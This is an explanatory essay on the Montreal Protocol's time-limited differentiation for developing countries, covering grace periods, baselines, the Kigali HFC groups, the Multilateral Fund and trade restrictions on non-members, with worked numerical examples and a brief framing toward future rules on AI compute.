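# Time-limited differentiation for developing countries under the Montreal Protocol, and whether it transfers to AI compute

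## What is the Montreal Protocol, and why did it treat developing countries differently?

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a treaty that limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Governments adopted it in Montreal on 16 September 1987, it took effect on 1 January 1989, and every member state of the United Nations has since ratified it. It first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, plastic foam and spray cans, and halons, which were used to put out fires.

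The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries about ten years longer than rich countries to meet its limits, and for CFCs the limit for both groups eventually fell to zero. Giving groups of countries different obligations under one set of rules is called differentiation, and the point at which their obligations become the same is called convergence. Anyone drafting international rules on compute, the chips and computing power behind AI systems, faces a similar choice about how to treat countries that start far behind, so the reasons for the protocol's design are relevant to them.

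### How CFCs destroy ozone

About 90 per cent of atmospheric ozone is in the stratosphere, more than 10 kilometres up, where it screens out harmful ultraviolet light, according to *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (2002) from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground. This stability makes them suitable for refrigeration, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), but it also lets them build up in the lower atmosphere until air currents carry them higher. There, ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), then loses it to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂), leaving the chlorine free to react again. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules this way.

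CFCs last for decades and mix through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne from one country does the same damage as a tonne from any other. No government can protect the ozone above its territory by cutting only its own emissions. But the damage is uneven. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) convened the treaty talks, and its *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) on the April 1987 session records that scientists advising the negotiators expected above-average ozone losses at high latitudes and smaller ones near the equator. On that forecast, many developing countries had less to gain from a treaty than Norway or Canada did.

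### From Vienna to Kigali

The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed governments to research and to unspecified "appropriate" measures. The Protocol then required rich countries to freeze CFCs and cut them by about half by 1999. It needed only eleven ratifications to take effect, provided that those countries accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Director of the United Nations Environment Programme* (1989) records that 29 countries and the European Economic Community (EEC), which together accounted for 83 per cent of consumption, had ratified it by the end of 1988. Rich countries used so much of the chemicals that they could have brought the treaty into force by themselves.

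The Protocol was later changed through amendments and adjustments. An amendment adds chemicals or rules and binds only the countries that ratify it. An adjustment tightens the limits on chemicals already on the list and binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. In *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000), the political scientist DeSombre credits adjustments with many of the most dramatic changes to the schedules. She also describes what the first three amendments added, and UNEP's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003) includes the fourth.

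| Year | Agreement | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | Research and cooperation, with no numerical limits |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Limits on five CFCs and three halons |
| 1990 | London Amendment | Ten more CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform; a fund for developing countries |
| 1992 | Copenhagen Amendment | Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), hydrobromofluorocarbons and methyl bromide; permanent status for the fund |
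| 1997 | Montreal Amendment | Licences for trade in the chemicals |
| 1999 | Beijing Amendment | Bromochloromethane |
| 2016 | Kigali Amendment | Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) |

HCFCs replaced CFCs in many uses and do less harm to ozone. HFCs came later. They contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, but they warm the climate. The Kigali Amendment phases HFCs down to a low level rather than phasing them out completely.

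### What the treaty counts

A controlled substance is a chemical on the Protocol's lists. Under the original definitions in UNEP's *Article 1*, it counts whether pure or in a mixture, but not once it is inside a manufactured product, so CFC-12 counts in a drum but not in a finished refrigerator. If a country fills refrigerators with CFCs and sells them abroad, the whole amount therefore counts toward its total and none counts toward the buyer's country's.

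Production means the amount a country makes, minus the amount it destroys by approved methods. UNEP's current definition also subtracts whatever is used entirely to make other chemicals, and it excludes recycled material. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-12, imports 200 and exports 500 therefore consumes 700 tonnes, even if its factories store half of that.

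The treaty then weights each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, the damage a tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. This depends on how long the chemical survives and how efficiently it destroys ozone once it reaches the stratosphere. CFC-12 has a potential of 1.0 and CFC-113 has 0.8, so if the same country also imports 100 tonnes of CFC-113, it adds 80 and its total becomes 780. Weighting makes halons count for much more. For 1986, members reported 210,901 tonnes of CFC-113 and only 11,463 tonnes of halon-1301, which has a potential of 10. After weighting, the figures are much closer, at 168,721 for CFC-113 and 114,630 for halon-1301.

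The choice of what to count affected poorer countries. The EEC wanted limits on production, which it thought would be easier to enforce. According to UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987), one expert at the February 1987 session warned that small countries could face higher prices or shortages if producing nations cut exports to keep their own customers supplied. A delegate from a developing country said that for his country, every term in the proposed formula was zero except imports. The final treaty limits both production and consumption.

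### Who used the chemicals

Developed countries consumed about 88 per cent of the world's CFCs and halons in 1986 and developing countries about 12 per cent, according to UNEP's *Report of the Secretariat on the Reporting of Data by the Parties* (1991). Developing countries together consumed roughly 141,000 of the 1.17 million unweighted tonnes, while the United States alone consumed 330,000. Consumption per person was about 1.4 kilograms in the United States, which had some 240 million people, and less than 0.1 kilograms in Brazil, which had about 140 million. The developing countries' share is less certain because UNEP had to estimate consumption for many countries that had not joined the Protocol, including China.

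A single year's consumption probably understates the difference in responsibility, since industrial countries had been releasing CFCs for decades. It is also a poor guide to future consumption, because CFCs were cheap, safe to handle and easy to make, and poorer countries had yet to buy most of their refrigerators. DeSombre reports an estimate by Friends of the Earth, a campaign group, that India and China alone would account for a third of world CFC consumption by 2008. Forecasts of this kind were already in dispute during the negotiations. In April 1987 an official of the US Environmental Protection Agency thought the scientists' scenarios probably underestimated growth in developing countries, while representatives of the European CFC industry questioned the growth rates.

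According to the attendance lists, India and China were absent from both the February and April sessions. In April, Ghana's delegate complained that so few experts from developing countries were taking part. Negotiators were therefore designing an offer to countries whose growth could undo the treaty, while the two largest of those countries were not there.

### The case for delay, and the case against

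Argentina was the bluntest in arguing that industrialised countries were responsible. Its delegate said in February that they caused more than 80 per cent of the pollution and polluted several times as much per head as developing countries, and that the rule for financing should be "whoever contaminates must pay". The working group on developing countries accepted the premise about responsibility, describing those countries' contribution to the problem as minimal.

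Other arguments concerned need and capacity. A working paper from the same session called the chemicals "essential and vital" to economic growth, and several experts wanted developing countries to be allowed additional use in line with their development plans. Argentina said that developing countries could not yet replace the chemicals and were in a very difficult economic situation. Even rich countries had few substitutes to offer. DeSombre notes that DuPont, the leading American producer, had dropped most of its research on substitutes around 1980 and resumed it only in 1986. Some developing countries also had weak administrations. When UNEP asked members for their 1986 figures, six developing countries answered that they had none, and the Maldives and Uganda asked for experts to help collect them.

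These arguments support different remedies. Need and lack of capacity justify extra time because both fade once affordable substitutes exist. Past responsibility has no such end point and bears more on who should pay, which the parties settled later in a separate agreement on funding.

Leniency also had a practical purpose. The February working group expected fair control measures to bring more countries into the treaty, and without the large developing countries, cuts elsewhere would eventually have done little to protect the ozone layer.

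But the delay risked encouraging new factories that used the old chemicals. The day after the signing, *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* in the Los Angeles Times listed the ten-year exemption among the treaty's "loopholes". Argentina had asked for lenient terms but also warned that leaving developing countries out of the system would encourage production facilities there. Egypt's delegate thought the risk was smaller, saying in April that exemptions alone would not increase emissions dramatically and that the real incentive to change would come from affordable substitutes.

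Later events gave the objection some support. DeSombre points out that developing countries could legally expand during the delay, that consuming more in the 1990s raised the level at which their consumption would later be frozen, and that they could expect others to pay for the eventual conversion. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The fund's managers ultimately disallowed that kind of payment.

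The treaty capped developing countries' consumption of the original CFCs and halons during the delay at 0.3 kilograms per person a year, but the cap was loose. China and India had about 1.9 billion people in 1987, so they could have consumed about 570,000 tonnes a year, close to half of what the world consumed in 1986. DeSombre judges that the treaty would have been politically impossible without obligations that started at different times. If she is right, avoiding the risk of a delay would have meant a treaty without the countries whose growth mattered most.

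### Exemption, fixed date or development test

The proposals of 1987 fall into three designs.

One option under discussion in February came close to a permanent exemption for developing countries, because the ceilings on annual CFC consumption would not have applied to them. It would have been the easiest design to accept and the worst for the ozone layer, because the exempt countries' consumption was the most likely to grow.

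Under a development test, a country's delay ends when it crosses some threshold. Egypt favoured setting a "red line" for each country. A country above its line would have to freeze and then reduce its use of the chemicals, while one below could increase its use. Another proposal let developing countries increase their use up to the current world average, which was about 0.24 kilograms per head in 1986. Both proposals used consumption of the chemicals, not income, as the measure of development. The advantage of such a test is that a country has no obligations before it reaches the threshold. But a slow-growing country might never reach it, one close to it would have a reason to stay just below, and a manufacturer of substitutes could not tell when its customers would have to switch.

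A fixed date removes that uncertainty, but it applies whether or not a country is ready. A draft article from the April session, which followed a Canadian proposal, would have exempted countries with low consumption per person for either five or ten years. After that, they would face controls "in a manner parallel to other members".

The Protocol mainly uses fixed dates. UNEP's *Article 5*, the current text on developing countries, entitles them to delay the original limits by ten years, and for later chemicals it sets specific calendar years. This delay is called a grace period. Countries that qualify for it are Article 5 parties, and all others are non-Article 5 parties. Qualifying involves a kind of development test, since a country must be a developing country and consume less than 0.3 kilograms per person of the original chemicals. However, the deadlines do not change with how rich or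 poor a country becomes. The grace period for each chemical ends on schedule, but Article 5 status itself has no expiry date.

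## How do the delayed schedules work?

Besides capping a developing country's consumption during the grace period, Article 5 sets the baseline for its later cuts. Other articles let rich countries keep some factories running to supply developing countries in the meantime. The parties have added to Article 5 with each new family of chemicals.

### Article 5, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 creates the ten-year delay for CFCs, halons, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. In UNEP's current text, a country may use the delay "in order to meet its basic domestic needs". The treaty's opening list of terms does not define that phrase, but the wording ties the delay to a country's own use rather than to exports. A country whose consumption was too high when it joined could still qualify if that consumption fell below 0.3 kilograms per person before 1999.

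Paragraph 2 sets the ceiling of 0.3 kilograms per person and a second ceiling of 0.2 kilograms per person for the chemicals that the parties listed in London in 1990. Because the ceilings are per person, a country's total allowance grows with its population.

Paragraph 3 sets the baseline, the past level from which a country's limits are calculated. Rich countries use 1986 for the original chemicals. Article 5 parties use their average for 1995 to 1997, or 0.3 kilograms per person if that is lower. For the London chemicals, they use 1998 to 2000. An Article 5 party that tripled its CFC consumption between 1986 and 1996 could therefore make its cuts from the higher figure.

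Under paragraph 4, an Article 5 party that cannot buy enough of a chemical may raise this with the Meeting of the Parties, the annual conference of all members. Paragraphs 5 to 7 link developing countries' duties to the money and technology they receive, and paragraph 8 required a review of their situation by 1995. Most of the dates are in paragraphs added later. Paragraph 8 bis has the dates for chemicals that the treaty covered by 1990, 8 ter for HCFCs and the pesticide methyl bromide, and 8 qua for HFCs.

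Take an invented country of 50 million people that used no halons and averaged 6,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs a year from 1995 to 1997. Its ceiling is 50 million × 0.3 kilograms, or 15,000 tonnes. It consumed 0.12 kilograms per person, well below the ceiling, so its baseline is its own average. Its limits are:

- 6,000 tonnes a year from July 1999
- 3,000 tonnes from 2005
- 900 tonnes from 2007
- zero from 2010

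The freeze holds a country at its baseline from July 1999. Before that date only the ceiling applied, so the country could legally have consumed 12,000 tonnes in 1998, twice its baseline, if it then returned to 6,000. If it had averaged 18,000 tonnes in the baseline years, it would have broken the ceiling, and its baseline would have been 15,000.

### Supplying countries that could still buy

The shortages that importing countries worried about in 1987 could have occurred in 1996, when rich countries had to stop consuming CFCs. So the parties let rich countries produce more than their own limits allowed, as long as the extra met Article 5 parties' basic domestic needs. Exports do not count as consumption, so a rich country could keep running a CFC plant after its own consumption had ended.

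In 1987 the extra production allowed for Article 5 parties was 10 per cent of the producing country's 1986 output, rising to 15 per cent once that country's own limit fell to half. The parties later replaced this with an allowance that shrank over time. The amended text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) bases the allowance on a producer's average CFC output for Article 5 parties in 1995 to 1997. A producer that made 10,000 tonnes a year for them in that period could make 8,000 tonnes from 2003, 5,000 from 2005, 1,500 from 2007 and none from 2010. The last three dates and percentages match those in Article 5 parties' own schedule, so supply and permitted demand fell together.

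Halons, methyl bromide and HCFCs had similar allowances, but HFCs do not. *Article 2J*, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat (the treaty's administrative office), sets HFC limits for non-Article 5 parties and allows no extra production to meet basic domestic needs. Developing countries had less need for such an allowance by the time the parties negotiated those limits, because China had become a leading producer.

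### The schedules side by side

The table gives the main limits on consumption. Each percentage is a cut from the group's own baseline.

| Chemical | Group | Baseline | First limit | Later cuts | End point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CFCs | Non-Article 5 | 1986 | Freeze, July 1989 | 75% in 1994 | Zero in 1996 |
| | Article 5 | Average of 1995–97, or 0.3 kg per person if lower | Freeze, July 1999 | 50% in 2005, 85% in 2007 | Zero in 2010 |
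| HCFCs | Non-Article 5 | HCFC consumption in 1989 plus 2.8% of CFC consumption in 1989 | Freeze, 1996 | 35% in 2004, 75% in 2010, 90% in 2015 | Zero in 2020, with up to 0.5% a year for servicing until 2030 |
| | Article 5 | Average of 2009–10 | Freeze, 2013 | 10% in 2015, 35% in 2020, 67.5% in 2025 | Zero in 2030, with an average of 2.5% a year for servicing and a few other uses until 2040 |
| Methyl bromide | Non-Article 5 | 1991 | Freeze, 1995 | 25% in 1999, 50% in 2001, 70% in 2003 | Zero in 2005 |
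| | Article 5 | Average of 1995–98 | Freeze, 2002 | 20% in 2005 | Zero in 2015 |
| HFCs | Non-Article 5, main group | Average of 2011–13 plus 15% of HCFC baseline | 10% cut, 2019 | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% cut in 2036 |
| | Non-Article 5, slower group | Average of 2011–13 plus 25% of HCFC baseline | 5% cut, 2020 | 35% in 2025, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% cut in 2036 |
| | Article 5, group 1 | Average of 2020–22 plus 65% of HCFC baseline | Freeze, 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 80% cut in 2045 |
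| | Article 5, group 2 | Average of 2024–26 plus 65% of HCFC baseline | Freeze, 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 | 85% cut in 2047 |

A zero in the table means zero as the treaty counts it, so some production and use can continue. The parties can permit essential or critical uses, and the methyl bromide limits exclude fumigation for quarantine and before shipment. In 2024, 39 parties reported using about 8,000 tonnes of methyl bromide for those two purposes, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). Factories also made almost 596,000 tonnes of phased-out chemicals that year. This is allowed largely because the treaty subtracts any amount used entirely to make other chemicals when it calculates production.

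Some chemicals had no delay. Article 5 parties had to stop using hydrobromofluorocarbons in 1996 and bromochloromethane in 2002, on the same dates as all other parties.

### Why ten years became fourteen

The CFC freeze took effect in developing countries exactly ten years after it did in rich ones, but the delay for the ban was fourteen years. Rich countries had to stop in 1996 and developing countries in 2010, rather than in 2006 as a ten-year delay would have required.

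In London in 1990, the parties agreed that rich countries would halve their consumption of the main CFCs by 1995, cut it by 85 per cent by 1997 and end it by 2000. Developing countries covered by Article 5 eventually had to meet the same targets ten years later, in 2005, 2007 and 2010. The parties tightened the schedules again in Copenhagen in 1992, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) recounts. Rich countries now had to stop in 1996, but the developing countries' dates did not change.

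The reason is a change of wording. Under the text in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)*, an Article 5 party could delay "its compliance with the control measures" by ten years. Read literally, this would have applied every later tightening to developing countries after a ten-year delay, so when the rich countries' ban moved to 1996, theirs would have moved to 2006. The parties added that changes to the London measures would apply to Article 5 parties only after the review due by 1995. After that review, they expressly tied the ten-year delay to the limits adopted in London.

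The gap for other chemicals depended on how far ahead of the London schedule rich countries phased them out. Rich countries gave up halons in 1994, sixteen years before developing countries had to. Methyl chloroform has the widest gap. Its end date under the London schedule was 2005, so developing countries had until 2015, but rich countries stopped in 1996, nineteen years earlier.

Because the delay followed an agreed schedule, developing countries and their manufacturers had dates they could plan around, and rich countries could not later shorten the delay without involving them. Nor did faster progress in rich countries automatically speed up progress elsewhere. If substitutes become cheap sooner than negotiators expect, this kind of delay will be longer than necessary until the parties agree to shorten it.

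### The 2007 acceleration for HCFCs

Developing countries (Article 5 parties) originally had to freeze HCFC consumption in 2016, at the 2015 level, and end it in 2040. In September 2007 the parties agreed to move the freeze to 2013 and the end date to 2030, and they added cuts in 2015, 2020 and 2025. Rich countries accepted a cut of 75 per cent in 2010 instead of 65 per cent. The parties made these changes as adjustments to the Protocol, so no country had to ratify them.

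The baseline also changed, so developing countries would now freeze their HCFC consumption at its average for 2009 and 2010 instead of its 2015 level. If a country's consumption was growing by 8 per cent a year, its 2015 level would have been about 50 per cent above that average, so it lost several years of growth as well as ten years of time.

In exchange, Article 5 parties may go on consuming small amounts of HCFCs after 2030, because an air conditioner bought in 2028 may still need refrigerant in 2035. Each party's consumption from 2030 to 2040 must average no more than 2.5 per cent of its baseline per year. A country with a baseline of 1,000 tonnes can use 250 tonnes over the decade, and it could use 100 of them in the first year if it used less later. The allowance covers the servicing of cooling and fire-protection equipment that existed on 1 January 2030, as well as medical sprays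 for burns and solvents for making rocket engines.

Rich countries are also allowed a smaller residual amount of HCFCs, at most 0.5 per cent of the baseline in any year from 2020 to 2029. The two groups will therefore have the same HCFC obligations only in 2040, although the headline phase-out date for developing countries is 2030.

### Kigali's groups

The Kigali Amendment of 2016 divided countries more finely, splitting Article 5 parties into two groups. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/2* lists the ten in group 2: Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. All other Article 5 parties, including China and Brazil, are in group 1. The decision also gives five non-Article 5 parties a slightly less strict schedule in the early years: Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan.

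Group 2 has later baseline years as well as later deadlines. World HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). If a country's consumption had kept growing at that pace, moving its baseline from 2020–22 to 2024–26 would have raised the HFC part of the baseline by 46 to 75 per cent. The parties also agreed to consider postponing this group's freeze by two years if demand grew fast enough.

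Heat is only part of what the ten group 2 countries have in common. Nine of them are among the 34 countries listed for a separate exemption, which covers certain types of air conditioner where peak monthly temperatures average above 35 degrees Celsius for at least two months a year. India is the exception, and many group 1 countries in Africa are also on the list. Expected growth seems to matter too. In the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/10*, the parties noted that several group 2 countries could have considerable demand for cooling equipment.

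A country cannot gain time by joining late. Nepal ratified the amendment in August 2025 but has the same 2024 freeze date as the rest of group 1. Pakistan and Saudi Arabia also joined recently and follow group 2's dates (International Institute of Refrigeration, *Looking back on 2025*). By October 2026, 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment.

### An HFC schedule in numbers

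The parties count HFCs in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Suppose a group 1 country averaged 10 million tonnes of HFCs in 2020 to 2022 and has an HCFC baseline of 4 million on the same scale. Its HFC baseline is 10 + (0.65 × 4), or 12.6 million tonnes. Its yearly limits are then:

- 12.6 million tonnes from 2024 to 2028
- 11.34 million from 2029 to 2034
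- 8.82 million from 2035 to 2039
- 6.3 million from 2040 to 2044
- 2.52 million from 2045

The freeze therefore lets the country consume 26 per cent more HFCs than it did in 2020–22. Its limit stays above the 2020–22 level even after the 10 per cent cut in 2029, and first falls below it in 2035. With the same figures in group 2's formula, a country's limit would still be 10.08 million tonnes in 2041. It would first drop below 10 million in 2042, to 8.82 million, and then fall to 1.89 million in a single step in 2047.

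The extra 65 per cent is there because developing countries were still replacing HCFCs in 2020, and their HCFC limit from 2020 to 2024 was also 65 per cent of the baseline. If the invented country switched all of that demand to HFCs with the same warming effect, it would reach 12.6 million tonnes without any growth in cooling. A country that went straight to refrigerants with little warming effect would have some of its allowance left over.

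The phase-down ends with similar but not identical obligations. A non-Article 5 party in the main group with the same 10 and 4 million tonnes would have a baseline of 10.6 million and a final limit of 1.59 million. The group 1 country's final limit of 2.52 million is nearly 60 per cent higher. Differences in the baseline last indefinitely under Kigali because the final limits are above zero, whereas for CFCs they stopped mattering in 2010, when the limit reached zero.

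Differences per person also last within each group. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, put China's HFC consumption in 2023 at 769.4 million tonnes, or 85 per cent of its baseline, in *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth*. That implies a baseline of about 905 million tonnes, so China's final cut of 80 per cent will leave it roughly 130 kilograms per person at today's population. Mozambique is in the same group and will make the same cut, but its baseline, which the UNEP Ozone Secretariat gives as 655,255 tonnes, will leave it about 4 kilograms per person. Part of the difference comes from the rules, which count the refrigerant inside air conditioners that China fills and exports as Chinese consumption.

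### Racing to raise the baseline

The parties set rich countries' baselines using years that were already over (1986 for the treaty signed in 1987, and 2011–13 for the 2016 Kigali deal), so those countries could not raise their baselines by consuming more. Developing countries' baseline years mostly lay ahead. The 1990 text used 1995–97, the 2007 decision used 2009–10, and Kigali used 2020–22 and 2024–26. Developing countries therefore had an incentive to consume more HCFCs and HFCs before the freeze, as DeSombre had noted for CFCs.

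The reward for inflating a baseline was large. If a group 1 country consumed one extra tonne of HFCs in each of the three baseline years, its baseline rose by one tonne. This allowed it to consume an extra 16.4 tonnes in total from 2024 to 2044, then 0.2 tonnes a year indefinitely. For CFCs, the same three tonnes allowed about seven extra tonnes before the limit reached zero. A phase-down therefore gives countries a stronger reason to inflate their baselines than a phase-out does. The CFC rules also capped the baseline at 0.3 kilograms per person, and the HFC formula has no equivalent cap.

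The best evidence that anyone acted on this incentive comes from China. Some producers hurried to finish HFC plants before the baseline period began, according to China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020). In 2019 they added capacity for 80,000 tonnes a year of R32, a common air-conditioning refrigerant, and 90,000 tonnes of two other HFCs.

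Producers then sold HFCs at a loss because they expected the government to allot quotas according to past sales, and each wanted a larger share. The Chinese newspaper Securities Times interviewed producers in early 2023, just after the baseline years. R32 was selling for 12,000 to 14,000 yuan a tonne and cost about 18,000 to make. At Juhua, the largest producer, HFC sales volume rose by 46 per cent in 2020 while prices fell by 32 per cent, and net profit dropped from 899 million yuan to 95 million. A representative of Sanmei, a rival, asked why anyone would go on selling at a loss in 2023, when sales no longer affected quotas. Another company, Yonghe, had already stopped making R32 because it thought it had sold enough.

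These accounts are stronger evidence of the motive than of the effect on China's national baseline. Companies competing for market share can take customers from one another without raising the national total, and exports count toward a country's production but not its consumption. The government also restrained the competition by freezing new capacity for five widely used HFCs on 1 January 2022, a year before the baseline period ended, according to Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants*.

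HFC production and consumption in Article 5 parties began to fall in 2023, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. That was the first year after group 1's baseline period and a year before the freeze began, so the timing is consistent with some inflation of the baseline. China's consumption in 2023 was 15 per cent below its baseline, and EIA argues that the formula leaves too much room for growth. But the credit for HCFCs would have left some of that room even without inflation.

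India's baseline years end on 31 December 2026. Its baseline formula uses average HFC production and consumption for 2024 to 2026, according to a government memorandum on PARIVESH, the country's portal for environmental permits. In July 2026 Gujarat Fluorochemicals announced that it would expand capacity to use its full refrigerant entitlement (Chemical Weekly, *GFL to expand refrigerant capacity; sets up semiconductor-focused chemicals arm*, 2026). This shows that the company was planning around the limits, but it is weak evidence that the baseline was inflated.

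Future baseline years can also hurt a country if its consumption is unusually low in those years. The COVID-19 pandemic cut HFC consumption in some countries from 2020 to 2022, and their limits will permanently reflect those years unless the parties revise them. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/16* names eight such countries, including Cuba, Rwanda and Saint Lucia, and postpones any review of their compliance until data for 2026 are available. Saint Lucia's baseline is 83,735 tonnes, but it consumed 104,747 tonnes in 2024, the first year of the freeze.

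## Why did large developing countries join?

China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol in 1987, although both consumed little enough per person to qualify for the ten-year delay. The delay made membership less burdensome, but members still faced a ceiling on consumption and, eventually, cuts, while countries outside the treaty faced neither.

In the 1987 text, the parties also undertook to "facilitate" access to substitutes and the provision of aid, credits and guarantees, but they did not name a sum, a donor or an institution (original wording reprinted in the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1993). DeSombre argues that the delay failed to persuade most developing countries to join because the treaty did not specify how they would get this help.

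UNEP's *Draft Decisions on the Financial Mechanism* (1990) lists 26 developing countries that had joined by May 1990, including Brazil, Mexico, Egypt, Malaysia and Thailand, out of about 130 that the treaty's members classed as developing. Countries that imported CFCs secured their supply by joining, because the treaty restricted trade with non-members. China and India, however, could make their own. DeSombre adds that if such producers had stayed out, they could have supplied other non-members and formed a separate trading bloc, which would have weakened the incentive for everyone else to join.

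### The London bargain

China and India argued that countries that had done little damage to the ozone layer should not have to pay to repair it. China called for an international fund in 1989. India wanted guaranteed access to the technology for making substitutes, which a few Western companies controlled. According to DeSombre, the United States at first opposed a fund because it feared a precedent for other environmental treaties.

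In May 1990 UNEP's executive director proposed wording that accepted much of India's position. It would have made developing countries' duty to meet the limits "subject to" financial help and the transfer of technology, including the means to make substitutes and their raw materials. A government could have read this to mean that it did not have to meet the limits until the help arrived.

The parties met in London from 27 to 29 June 1990 and adopted a softer provision. Under the London Amendment, contained in UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), both developing countries' capacity to comply and their actual compliance "will depend upon" the effective delivery of money and technology. A country that receives too little help still has a duty to comply, but it can notify the treaty's secretariat that it has taken all practicable steps and still cannot do so. The next Meeting of the Parties then decides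 what to do, and until it does, nobody can invoke the non-compliance procedure against that country.

The amendment also created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of complying. Donors had to provide this money on top of their existing aid. Governments also promised to take every practicable step to transfer substitutes on fair and favourable terms, but they could not guarantee the transfer because private companies owned most of the technology.

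Developing countries also gained voting power. Under the 1987 rules, two-thirds of the parties could tighten the limits if they accounted for at least half of all parties' consumption, so the largest consumers had a decisive say. The London Amendment replaced the consumption test with a requirement for majorities among both developed and developing countries, so developing countries could block tighter limits if most of them were opposed.

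China joined on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992. DeSombre concludes that the Fund had its intended effect, but her evidence is the order of events, and she quotes neither government on why it joined. Brazil fits the pattern less well. DeSombre dates its entry to 1992, but it was already on the May 1990 list, before the parties adopted the Fund. It may have joined expecting money, since negotiators were drafting the terms by then.

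### How Article 4 restricted trade

Article 4 of the Protocol restricted members' trade with non-members, starting with the chemicals themselves. From 1 January 1990, members had to ban imports of the original CFCs and halons from non-members.

Restrictions on exports came later. Under the 1987 text, developing-country members could not sell these chemicals to non-members from 1993. Rich members could, but they could no longer subtract those sales when calculating their own consumption. A rich country that made 1,000 tonnes and sold 200 to a non-member would have counted as consuming all 1,000. The London Amendment replaced this with a ban on exports to non-members by every member from 1 January 1993.

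The next step covered products containing the chemicals. In June 1991 the parties adopted a list that included refrigerators, freezers, air conditioners for vehicles and buildings, most aerosols, portable fire extinguishers and insulation panels. It took effect on 27 May 1992, and members then had a year to ban imports of these products from non-members. A member could opt out by objecting, as Singapore did, although by late 1992 it intended to withdraw its objection for most of the list.

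Article 4 also allowed for a ban on products made with the chemicals but not containing them. Electronics factories, for example, cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, and a customs officer could not tell from looking at a finished radio whether it had been made this way. Experts judged such a ban unworkable and the parties never adopted it, according to Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), a pamphlet by the economist Scott Barrett. Article 4 therefore did not stop a country outside the treaty from exporting electronics cleaned with CFCs.

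Members also agreed to discourage exports of technology for making or using the chemicals, and to give no new subsidies, credits or guarantees for exports that would help non-members produce them. Equipment for recycling the chemicals or developing substitutes was exempt.

The London Amendment widened the definition of a non-member. A country that had joined the 1987 treaty but not accepted the limits on a newer chemical counted as a non-member for that chemical. A government that accepted the CFC limits but rejected those on carbon tetrachloride could not continue to trade carbon tetrachloride freely with countries that had accepted the limits on it.

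A country that had not joined could escape the bans if the Meeting of the Parties found, from data the country had submitted, that it fully complied with the limits and with Article 4 itself. In November 1992 the parties exempted Colombia on these terms from 1 January 1993 until its membership took effect. They also gave other non-members until 31 March 1993 to submit data and claim a provisional exemption.

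The exemption made the restrictions easier to defend, because a country could avoid them by controlling its chemicals. But it was a poor substitute for membership. To qualify, a country had to comply with the general limits, and the wording did not mention the ten-year delay. Read literally, the exemption would have held a developing country outside the treaty to the rich countries' schedule. That country would also have had no claim on the Fund.

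### How trade restrictions change the decision to join

Protecting the ozone layer creates a free-rider problem. Every country benefits from the others' cuts whether or not it makes any itself, so each would prefer to leave the cuts to others. Barrett argues that trade restrictions can turn this into a coordination problem, in which a country wants to join as long as enough others do.

In a hypothetical example with ten countries, joining costs each country 4, after subtracting what it gains from its own cuts. Staying out costs nothing, and a country benefits from the others' cuts either way. Without trade restrictions, each country therefore stays out, however many others have joined.

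Now suppose that members and non-members stop trading the restricted goods with each other, and that a country loses 1 for each country it can no longer trade with. If *k* of the other nine countries have joined, a country that joins pays 4 and loses 9 − *k* in trade, while a country that stays out loses *k*. Joining costs less when 4 + (9 − *k*) is less than *k*, which is true when *k* is at least seven.

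| Other countries inside | Cost of joining | Cost of joining if a fund pays 3 | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 9 |

Two outcomes are stable. If nobody has joined, no country wants to be the first, because it would lose trade with all nine others. If all ten have joined, none wants to leave, because there are no outsiders and the restrictions don't block any member's trade.

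A fund that pays 3 of the 4 lowers the tipping point from seven to six, which can decide how many countries join. Suppose six rich countries have joined for reasons of their own. Without the fund, joining would cost a seventh country 7 and staying out would cost it 6, so membership stops at six. With the fund, joining costs it only 4, so it joins. The eighth then has an even stronger reason to join, and so on up to ten.

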